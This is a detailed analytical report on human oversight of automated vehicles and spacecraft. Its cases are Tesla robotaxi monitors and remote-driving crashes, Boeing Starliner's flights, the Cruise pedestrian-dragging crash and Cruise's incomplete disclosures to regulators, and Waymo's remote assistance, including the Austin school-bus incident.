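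With the monitor gone, nobody has the job of watching the car. Tesla's remote staff wait for requests from the automation or from a rider, and "do not connect to vehicles at will", as Steakley (2026) wrote in Tesla's reply to Senator Markey. If the software makes a mistake without recognising it, the staff get no request unless a passenger notices and calls. The complaint that NHTSA was examining in October alleges this sort of mistake, that the cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones. A monitor who saw the school sign could have noticed the speed. The complaint is based on three videos, and NHTSA had not yet decided whether to investigate further.

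Monitors on board did not prevent every mistake. In January 2026 a Tesla with a monitor reversed into the corner of a kerb at 2 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13646*, a copy of Tesla's filing to NHTSA. Monitors could not have prevented some other collisions. In one, described in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13237*, the Tesla was stopped at a red light when a motor scooter came up behind it. Tesla stopped redacting its descriptions of the collisions in May 2026, and Electrek then judged that inattentive human drivers had caused most of them.

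### Crashes under remote control

Steakley described remote driving as a last resort for moving a stuck car. Besides the 10 mph limit, staff may take control only when the car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph. The system checks the connection quality and the car's condition before accepting commands.

Several of the reported crashes happened while a remote driver was controlling the car. In July 2025 a monitor in Austin asked for help because the car would not move. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, and the monitor suffered minor injuries. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* records that the remote driver took over while the car was stopped and drove straight ahead; the car hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May a remote driver in Houston was getting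 a car out of a dead-end street when it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla that uses NHTSA's files, reports five such crashes through the end of September. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue before the person took over. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote driver at the controls.

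The first two crashes are odd because the car had two human overseers. If the monitors were in the passenger seat, they had the best view but no pedals, and the other overseer, who had the controls, was relying on cameras. Delay may have made things worse, since a car at 9 mph travels about four feet in three-tenths of a second. Tesla did not give the Senate inquiry any figures for its delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contributed.

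The speed limit kept the damage small but did not prevent the collisions. In the formula from the first section, these collisions count toward h, the harm that people do by intervening. Electrek pointed out that every remote intervention in the crash reports had ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out interventions that ended safely. Five collisions would be alarming in 50 recoveries but not in 50,000, and Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff drive cars remotely.

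Motorhead found that in two of the five collisions, Tesla had not entered a remote operator in the field for the driver and mentioned one only in the written description. Tesla marked its automated driving system as engaged in all five. Anyone counting from the data fields alone would have attributed collisions to the software when a person was driving.

### Why the crash rates cannot be compared

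Figures from two sources allow a rough comparison of Tesla's crash record with and without monitors. Fortune (2026) calculated a rate for the early service from 14 crashes and an estimated 800,000 miles. Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes over nearly two million miles through September 2026. The ranges in the table cover only the uncertainty from chance and assume that crashes happen independently at a steady rate.

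| | Miles | Crashes | Miles per crash | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 800,000 | 14 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | Nearly 2,000,000 | 24 | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The cars went about 45% further between crashes after the monitors left, but the two ranges overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. Even a clear difference would not show that monitors are useless or harmful, because much else changed between the two periods.

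Tesla used safety monitors when its software was new and removed them where it considered the system ready. Later cars ran newer software, some of them in other cities, and cars on faster roads were supervised for longer. A company that removes monitors from its easiest trips first will make driverless operation look safer than it would be on harder trips. A fair comparison of cars with and without monitors would require similar cars running the same software on the same roads.

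Crash reporting is another weakness. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an audit after finding that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). If late filing continued, the most recent months will look safer than they were. The severity labels can also mislead. NHTSA's data list a September 2026 crash in Dallas as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders, one of whom said they had sought medical care.

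The robotaxis' crash rate seems to have fallen during the driverless period, although Motorhead argues that their record got worse. The first nine crashes came in roughly 380,000 miles, or one per 42,000, and the other 15 in about 1.6 million, or one per 107,000. The monthly count rose from three in each of May, June and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage rose faster. This comparison holds only if the two mileage totals count the same kind of driving and few reports are still missing.

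Crash counts also leave out the collisions that monitors prevented. Measuring a monitor's contribution would require a record of each intervention and an estimate of what the car would have done without it. The airline data have the same gap.

The Cybercab's first two months show that simply comparing crashes with and without a test driver can mislead. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives a total of eight crashes, some of which may also be among Motorhead's 24. The four in driverless service all happened at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Both crashes with reported injuries happened with a test driver on board, during trials at higher speed.

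## Starliner, flown with and without astronauts

Boeing's Starliner is a capsule built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It normally flies itself, but controllers on the ground monitor it and send commands, and astronauts can take over by hand. It flew empty in December 2019 and May 2022, then carried two astronauts to the station in June 2024 and returned without them. Few other vehicles allow such a close comparison of flights with and without people. The same capsule, *Calypso*, flew in 2019 and 2024, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026).

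The comparison is still imperfect. Boeing changed the software between flights, and each flight needed a new service module, the section that holds most of the thrusters. The module burns up before the capsule lands, so engineers cannot inspect the failed parts, as CBS News noted in *Boeing's Starliner successfully docks with space station after challenging rendezvous* (2024).

### The wrong clock in 2019

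NASA reported in early 2020 that, on Starliner's first flight, a coding error made the capsule set its clock from its Atlas V rocket too early, before the rocket had set the correct liftoff time in the final part of the countdown. After separation, Starliner therefore followed the wrong part of its flight plan. It missed the engine burn that should have put it into its planned orbit, and its thrusters fired far more than planned. Ten of them failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026), and the capsule used too much fuel to reach the station.

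The controllers had trouble intervening because radio interference kept disrupting the link that carried their commands.

Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, said after the launch that astronauts on board would have been safe and might have rescued the mission. He may well have been right about the clock problem. A crew would have known when the engines were due to fire, felt that they had not fired, and had controls that did not depend on the radio. But he spoke before any investigation, and nobody has tested the claim.

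A crew would have been less help with the second software error, which affected the capsule's separation from its service module before landing. The displays would have shown astronauts no sign of the error because that step had not yet run. The clock error prompted engineers to check the code for later phases of the flight, and they found the second error and corrected it before the separation.

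### The thruster failures in 2022

Boeing planned a second uncrewed test for August 2021 but called off the launch when 13 of the 24 valves in the oxidiser supply stuck shut. It replaced the service module and flew in May 2022. Three rear-facing thrusters failed on the way, but Starliner had enough others to reach the station.

The failures had little effect on the flight because the spare thrusters worked, but they were a warning. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that the investigations after both uncrewed flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a problem as unexplained. Tests before the 2019 flight had indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits Boeing had qualified them for. NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight without resolving it. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), investigators of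 that flight later concluded that accepting the risk in this way had misrepresented how serious it was.

### The approach in June 2024

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on 5 June 2024. They flew the capsule by hand for about two hours that day to test its handling, according to Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024). By the time the crew went to sleep, controllers had identified three leaks of helium, the gas that pressurises the propulsion system. The controllers closed the leaking lines overnight, which disabled six of the 28 small manoeuvring thrusters, and reopened the lines for the approach.

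The next day, the flight software shut off five of these thrusters as the capsule neared the station. The software compares each thruster's performance with its expected performance and stops using any thruster that falls outside the limits. NASA's investigation report, released in February 2026, describes the result as a temporary loss of control in six degrees of freedom, meaning movement along three axes and rotation around them. The loss was partial, but Starliner could not move forward, towards the station, and its control of pitch and yaw was degraded, so it could not dock.

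The table shows how the work was divided from then on.

| Stage | Flight software | Astronauts | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Shuts off five thrusters | | |
| Hold | | Wilmore keeps the capsule in position by hand | Keep the capsule at least 200 metres from the station |
| Recovery | | Williams carries out the test firings, by one account | Test-fire the thrusters and restore four |
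| Docking | Flies the final approach and docks | Monitor the approach | Check the systems and approve the docking |

Wilmore held the capsule steady, which gave the controllers time to work on the thrusters. The crew flew manually for about an hour that day. Manual flying could not restore the lost thrusters, because the hand controller used the same thrusters as the automation.

Accounts differ on who recovered the thrusters. CBS News credits flight controllers with testing them one by one, and NASA's *Boeing’s Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station* credits "mission teams". But FOX 5 Atlanta's *Boeing Starliner spacecraft docks at ISS with NASA astronauts after dramatic approach* reports that NASA had Williams carry out the firings. They are compatible if the controllers chose the tests and judged the results while Williams operated the controls in the capsule. In any case, the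 recovery depended on people on the ground who could study the thruster data while someone else flew.

The controllers and crew also had to decide whether to continue. Isaacman said they had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules. The investigators agreed with the decision to continue. Backing away for another attempt, or returning directly to Earth, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the astronauts in greater danger. An automated system that followed the rules as written might have chosen one of those options, although Isaacman did not say which rules had been challenged.

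The people who overrode the software did not fully understand the fault. Mark Nappi, Boeing's programme manager, said after docking that the thrusters seemed to be firing normally and that the software's limits were probably too strict. Investigators later concluded that the thrusters probably did have a physical problem. Some of the oxidiser had turned to vapour, and Teflon parts in the valves had bulged and restricted its flow. Turning the thrusters back on was still the right decision, since the crew needed them to dock, but its success was poor evidence that the thrusters were sound.

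The investigators found that manual flying "did not specifically contribute" to the thruster shutdowns, according to SpaceQ (2026), although a pilot can heat thrusters by making them fire often. They listed the firing commands from the guidance and control system as a probable factor. The 2022 flight supports their finding about manual flying, because thrusters facing the same way failed then with nobody on board.

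It is harder to tell whether an empty capsule would have docked. Controllers could probably have run similar test firings by radio, but nobody has shown whether the automation could have held position with five thrusters off. Failure would also have mattered much less, because controllers could have abandoned the docking and lost only a test flight, provided the capsule stayed clear of the station.

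### Why NASA brought the capsule home empty

Once the astronauts were on the station, NASA no longer had to decide within an hour. In June, NASA (2024) said it wanted more time with the data before putting them back in the capsule. Engineers tested a thruster on the ground in New Mexico in July and then fired the thrusters on the docked Starliner. The Space Review reported that all of them performed close to normal except the one that controllers had failed to recover in June.

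The housings around Starliner's thrusters trapped more heat than engineers had expected, and nobody could fully explain why the four failed thrusters had recovered, according to Scientific American. The thrusters might fail again on the way home. In the worst case, the capsule could hit the station or tumble during re-entry and burn up.

NASA decided in August to fly the capsule back empty and keep Wilmore and Williams on the station until they could return in a SpaceX Dragon capsule. It said the empty flight would still supply test data without exposing the crew to unnecessary risk. The astronauts had been useful during the approach, but if they had been aboard for the return and the capsule had been lost, both would have died.

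A simple inequality shows when a crew's skill justifies that risk. Let q be the chance that Starliner is lost on the way home if nobody on board intervenes, and r the share of those losses that a crew could prevent. Let d be the risk of the alternative, including the extra months in orbit. Ignoring any harm the crew might do by intervening, Starliner is the safer way home for them only if

q(1 − r) < d

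Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 1 in 500. If the crew could prevent half of the losses (r = 0.5), Starliner would be the safer choice as long as q was below 1 in 250. If they could prevent none (r = 0), q would have to be below 1 in 500. NASA could not estimate q precisely because it did not understand the thrusters, and r was probably low for faults that left the crew with too few thrusters to steer.

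Returning Starliner empty carried its own risk, because nobody on board could take over if the capsule drifted towards the station as it left. It undocked safely in September 2024. The Space Review reported that, for the journey, NASA and Boeing had disabled the software that shuts off malfunctioning thrusters. Two thrusters ran hotter than expected during the deorbit burn, which slows a spacecraft so that it falls out of orbit, but they kept working. Steve Stich, NASA's commercial crew programme manager, did not immediately know whether the software would have shut them off.

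Then a different kind of thruster, one of 12 on the capsule itself, failed to fire during the descent. Investigators suspect that acid formed by leftover propellant had corroded it. Only one other thruster could turn the capsule around the same axis. If it had also failed with astronauts on board, that failure "would have resulted in a loss of crew", the investigators wrote. A pilot could not have helped, because no working thruster would have been left for that axis.

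Starliner landed on target, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip. This does not mean NASA was wrong to bring the capsule back without them, because it had to decide on the evidence it had in August. The descent also revealed a weakness outside the service module, which had been the main concern.

### Human-rating rules

Before NASA lets a spacecraft carry its astronauts routinely, it must certify the design as "human-rated". This is the spaceflight counterpart of aircraft certification. To qualify, the design must let astronauts control the spacecraft's path and orientation by hand, although NASA can make an exception during the climb through the atmosphere. It must also let them override the automation unless doing so would itself cause a disaster.

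Test pilots rate a craft's handling from 1 to 10, where 1 is excellent, and NASA requires a 3 or better for manual control. Wilmore said he was tempted to give Starliner a 1, which he had never given as a test pilot.

The rules cover backups separately, under fault tolerance, and good handling cannot make up for missing ones. A spacecraft must survive at least one failure that could otherwise kill the crew, and at least one mistaken action by an operator. NASA set a stricter requirement for Starliner's deorbit burn, which had to remain possible after two failures, but the propulsion system did not meet it. The flaw had been in the design since early development, but nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed launch.

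NASA and SpaceX also disagree over how to certify manual control of the lander SpaceX is building to take astronauts to the Moon. An audit in March 2026 found the dispute unresolved, according to The Journal of Space Commerce. The audit also found that the planned uncrewed demonstrations did not fully follow the principle of testing a vehicle as it will fly.

### What the uncrewed tests could prove

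NASA used Starliner's uncrewed flights as steps towards certification and intended the 2024 flight to be the last step. Aerospace America reported that NASA would then have approved the design for routine trips to the station. An uncrewed test exposes the whole vehicle to real conditions without risking a crew. The 2019 flight revealed two software errors and a communication fault that Boeing had missed in ground testing.

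A successful flight reveals much less about backups it did not need than about the systems it used. Starliner performed its deorbit burn in 2019 and 2022 even though it lacked the required fault tolerance. Engineers have to find that kind of flaw by analysing the design and testing its parts. Starliner has landed safely all three times, but three landings are too few to establish that it is reliable. At the 95% confidence level, its chance of failing to land safely could still be as high as 63%. The true figure is presumably far lower, but showing that requires engineering evidence.

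That evidence had gaps, and the investigators found that Starliner's sensors should have sent readings more often so that engineers could detect and diagnose faults more easily. NASA had also bought Starliner's flights largely as a service and left much of the development to Boeing. Isaacman said the agency therefore lacked the knowledge "required to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft", as SpacePolicyOnline reported in *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

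NASA wanted two companies able to carry crews, and this also affected how it judged the risks. Some people involved in the 2024 debate felt they had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. In the European study of airline pilots, by contrast, a lack of proof that the change was safe was enough to stop it.

NASA did not classify the 2024 flight as a mishap until February 2026, when it assigned the most serious category, Type A. This category covers an unexpected loss of controlled flight as well as deaths and expensive damage. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said an earlier classification would have made it much clearer who had authority to decide how the crew came home.

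### Starliner in late 2026

Starliner still has no human-rating certification. In a June 2026 audit, NASA's inspector general attributed this to helium leaks, propulsion failures and parachute problems, according to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*. NASA could not say when Starliner would be certified, Wall reported in *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* (2026).

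The next flight, Starliner-1, will carry cargo and no crew. By late October, NASA and Boeing had assembled the spacecraft and scheduled the launch for January 2027. Controllers will test the thrusters and helium system extensively on the way to the station. If the flight goes well, Starliner will carry astronauts again in mid-2028, with Warren Hoburg in command, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). The station is due to retire in 2030, but NASA also wants to use Starliner for the commercial stations that may follow it.

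Starliner-1 will test changes that Boeing has made to keep the service module cooler. After that flight, Boeing will finish redesigning the module's thruster valves and fit new thrusters to the crew capsule, according to *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (Xinhua, 2026). Unless NASA adds another uncrewed test, the first flight with the redesigned valves and new thrusters will have astronauts on board.

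## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The car was empty, and nobody was watching it remotely when it hit her.

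Most of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) published both reports after redacting parts of the engineering analysis.

### Two collisions and a pull-over

The Cruise car and a Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The woman then entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the times and speeds from the two reports.

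| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
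| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Rises to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A wheel-speed mismatch triggers a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have avoided the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, as she landed in the lane, would have stopped the car in time. The software braked about half a second too late. It had been tracking the woman and the Nissan and had predicted paths for them that indicated a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path.

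A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who saw the Nissan strike her would have begun braking between 0.9 seconds before the second impact and 0.1 seconds after it, so only the quickest might have stopped in time. A cautious driver could have had more time to stop by slowing down earlier. Koopman notes that the Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

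### Why the car moved again

After detecting the collision, the software used the object's tracked position just before impact to determine which side of the car had been hit. But the woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar, which maps its surroundings with lasers, detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but Cruise had programmed it to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact.

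The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software rejected the spot and tried to reach another, which could have moved the car up to 100 feet. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though it had misjudged the impact.

After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it made no difference that it had lost track of the woman as a person. Cruise's rules therefore let a car drive on after hitting a possible pedestrian if the software judged the impact to be from the side. Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed, which points to the design.

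The woman's body held the car back, and one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car, which ended the dragging. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

### What a driver in the seat would have felt

A driver would probably have seen the woman land on the bonnet, felt the hard braking and then felt the wheel go over her. The car recorded much of this. Its accelerometers registered a peak of 1.17 g, its anti-lock brakes activated as the wheel ran over her, and its traction control activated when she resisted the car's movement. But the software did not infer from these signals that she was underneath. A person could have inferred it just from noticing that a woman who had been in front of the car a moment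 ago was now out of sight.

Exponent judged that an alert driver would have known that there had been some kind of impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Cruise was paying for the analysis, which makes a finding this unfavourable to it somewhat more credible, but the finding is an inference because nobody tested drivers in the same situation. Human drivers have also dragged victims without realising it, and a driver may panic, or flee as the Nissan's driver did. But a driver who suspected that the woman might be under the car would have had enough reason to stay stopped, even without knowing exactly where she was.

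Bodily cues also reach people who are not watching the road. The safety driver in Tempe had been looking down until about a second before the crash, yet she braked 0.7 seconds after it. The Cruise car took 1.78 seconds to stop. If a safety driver on board had braked as quickly as the Tempe driver, and the brake pedal overrode the automation, the car would not have started moving again.

### What the remote staff saw, and when

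Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona who responded only when a car sent a request for help. After the impact, the car sent them a request with a three-second video, but it pulled over without waiting for an answer.

By Koopman's timeline, Cruise's remote assistants had live video and sound within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. That left them perhaps four seconds to understand what had happened and stop the car. They might have had time to help if it had stayed where it was, just as Starliner's controllers could test its thrusters one at a time because an astronaut was holding the capsule steady.

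It is unclear how much the remote team understood. A Cruise employee who interviewed them the following week noted that one had seen the woman flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", while another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman takes this to mean that the team knew about the dragging almost at once. But they could have seen the car move without realising that someone was underneath it. Quinn Emanuel could not settle the matter because one of the two declined an interview and the other did not reply.

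California requires a driver who injures someone to stop, and police cited the Nissan's driver for failing to do so. Nobody was in the Cruise car, and a bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called, although the remote staff had clearly seen a collision with a pedestrian. About eight minutes after the crash, emergency workers began speaking to a remote assistant through the car and repeatedly told the assistant to keep it still. Firefighters then lifted the car off the pedestrian. Cruise at first classed the crash as minor and took two hours to upgrade its severity.

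### How a safety manoeuvre can do harm

The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Despite the name, SAE International's definition does not require the risk to be as low as possible, and California's rules require only a "low-risk operating condition". Neither definition covers the risk of reaching that condition. After a collision, the car has to pull over using sensors and software that may have just misread the situation.

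Staying put can also do harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists about ten robotaxis that stalled together in San Francisco in 2023 and a driverless car that reportedly blocked an ambulance heading to a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads or disrupting their work. Koopman suspects that these complaints led Cruise to programme the immediate pull-over, though the published reports don't give this reason.

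Whether the car should move depends on how likely it is that someone is trapped underneath. Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Moving is justified only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. After a car hits a possible pedestrian on a quiet city street, the chance cannot be assumed to be anywhere near that low. On a motorway, where a stationary car may cause a fatal crash, moving could be justified even if the chance were higher.

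The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and his chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise paused its driverless service on 26 October, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, two days after California had suspended its permits.

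In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars because a car might pull over when it should stay still, particularly after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise told NHTSA that with the new software the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. That would have prevented the dragging but not the first impact. Koopman wanted a broader rule requiring a car that hits a pedestrian to wait for a remote person's confirmation before it moves.

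### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had stopped and then moved on, apparently with the woman underneath. He had worked this out from data held by the remote assistance centre. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging unless someone asked.

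The engineer played the video from his home computer, and according to Cruise his internet connection kept failing. Nobody at the mayor's office, NHTSA or California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked about the dragging. The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present say they played the whole video, and a check of the engineer's computer did not show which account was right. That afternoon the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport officials. They noticed that the car moved again after its first stop, and had the video replayed several times.

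Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although the rules require a description of what happens after a crash. It had assigned the reports to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first one. The third report included it, after GM pressed for a fuller account. Meanwhile, Cruise kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior staff knew it had not.

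The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise's silence about the car's second movement had kept the DMV from assessing the danger. The DMV had learned of that movement from another agency.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the firm's report left out GM's internal discussions.

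Later events also weaken the finding. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which regulates paid rides. By then Vogt had resigned and Cruise had cut about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

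These omissions mattered more because Cruise held most of the evidence. The robotaxi had no driver for police to question, the Nissan's driver had fled, and the woman was badly hurt. The detailed record of the crash was inside the robotaxi, but police let Cruise take it away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. There was some independent evidence on the street, including a trail of blood that a Cruise contractor photographed. But even Exponent had to rely on data from Cruise, and said it could not guarantee that the data were complete.

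### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road between two vehicles in a line of stopped traffic. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the car's speed as 17 mph before it braked. She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

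The car stopped in its lane almost immediately and stayed there. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Stopping in the lane blocked it for a while, but gave a person the chance to look before the car moved.

The Santa Monica crash was a much easier test than the one in San Francisco. The girl had walked away, so the crash did not show whether the software or the assistant would have noticed someone trapped under the car. The assistant also could not have prevented the collision. NHTSA opened an investigation within a week, and in March the NTSB was still investigating the cause.

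## Waymo's remote assistants

Eleven days before the crash in Santa Monica, another empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, but hit nobody. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, says that its assistants only advise its cars, which can reject the advice. The Austin car had correctly stopped, but it then accepted the wrong answer.

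### How a car asks for help

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the procedure in a letter to Senator Markey in February 2026.

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question with images from its cameras. It may do this even when the software could confidently carry on alone.
2. Waymo's system gives the question to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request.
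3. The software stays in control while the agent looks. In the vast majority of cases, it settles the question before the agent replies.
4. Otherwise the agent answers, on average within seconds of the request.
5. The software uses the answer or rejects it, and the agent goes back into a pool to wait for another car.

The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. If a car is stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road, this team can also make it move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February they had used this tool only in training.

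Roughly half of the 70 or so agents on duty at any time are in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. Each agent on duty serves about 43 cars. No company would tell the Senate inquiry how often its agents step in, but Waymo's other figures imply an upper limit. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, which is about 24,000 miles every hour, or 340 for each agent on duty. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, an agent working nonstop could give 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate is probably far lower, because Waymo needs spare agents for busy periods.

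McNamara also wrote that when a Waymo car detects a collision, it alerts an agent within about a tenth of a second, but that Waymo designed the software to pull over with or without the agent's confirmation. The car in Santa Monica waited for an assistant, as Koopman had wanted after the Cruise crash, so the software apparently does not pull over after every collision. McNamara did not explain when it waits.

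### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

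Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its question, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went by on the Waymo's side of the road before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them driven by people.

The NTSB has not said what images the agent saw or why the answer was wrong, so the possible explanations here are guesses. The wording may have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a "No" could answer either. A still image might have caught the lights between flashes, or one of the passing cars might have hidden the stop arms.

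The agent had no obvious need to hurry, since the Waymo was stationary and waiting for the bus to leave would have delayed it by a minute or so. However, Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which gives them some reason to answer quickly. It also suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has retrained.

The software stopped where the five human drivers did not, which weakens any claim that a person at the wheel would have done better. But the intervention turned a correct stop into a violation, so it counts towards h, the harm that people do by intervening, in the formula from the first section.

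### Why the car accepted the answer

Every company in the Senate inquiry said its software would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more plausible when the car's sensors can check the advice. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can refuse. In Austin, the agent told the software that the signals were off. Once the software accepted this, driving on appeared legal and nothing was in the way, so a collision check would not have stopped the car. The software had asked because it was unsure, so it was also poorly placed to check the answer.

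Even if agents rarely make mistakes, a much larger share of their "No" answers can be wrong. In a hypothetical example, a car stops 1,000 times for what may be an active school bus, and the signals are on in 900 of those cases. Agents answer correctly 99% of the time, so they wrongly say "No" in 9 of the 900 cases and correctly say "No" in 99 of the other 100. Of the 108 "No" answers, 9 are wrong, or one in 12. A car that drove on after every "No" would therefore pass an active school bus once in every 12 times it drove on.

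If the car needed a "No" from two agents who made their mistakes independently, the share would fall to about one in 1,100. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear image may make the same mistake. Waymo could also have its cars wait whenever the software classifies an active school bus as likely, whatever the agent says. That would sometimes hold up traffic behind a parked bus, but the delay is minor compared with the risk to a child crossing the road.

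### The recall and later incidents

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months, and Waymo traced many of the earlier cases to its software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that Waymo deployed widely in September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road.

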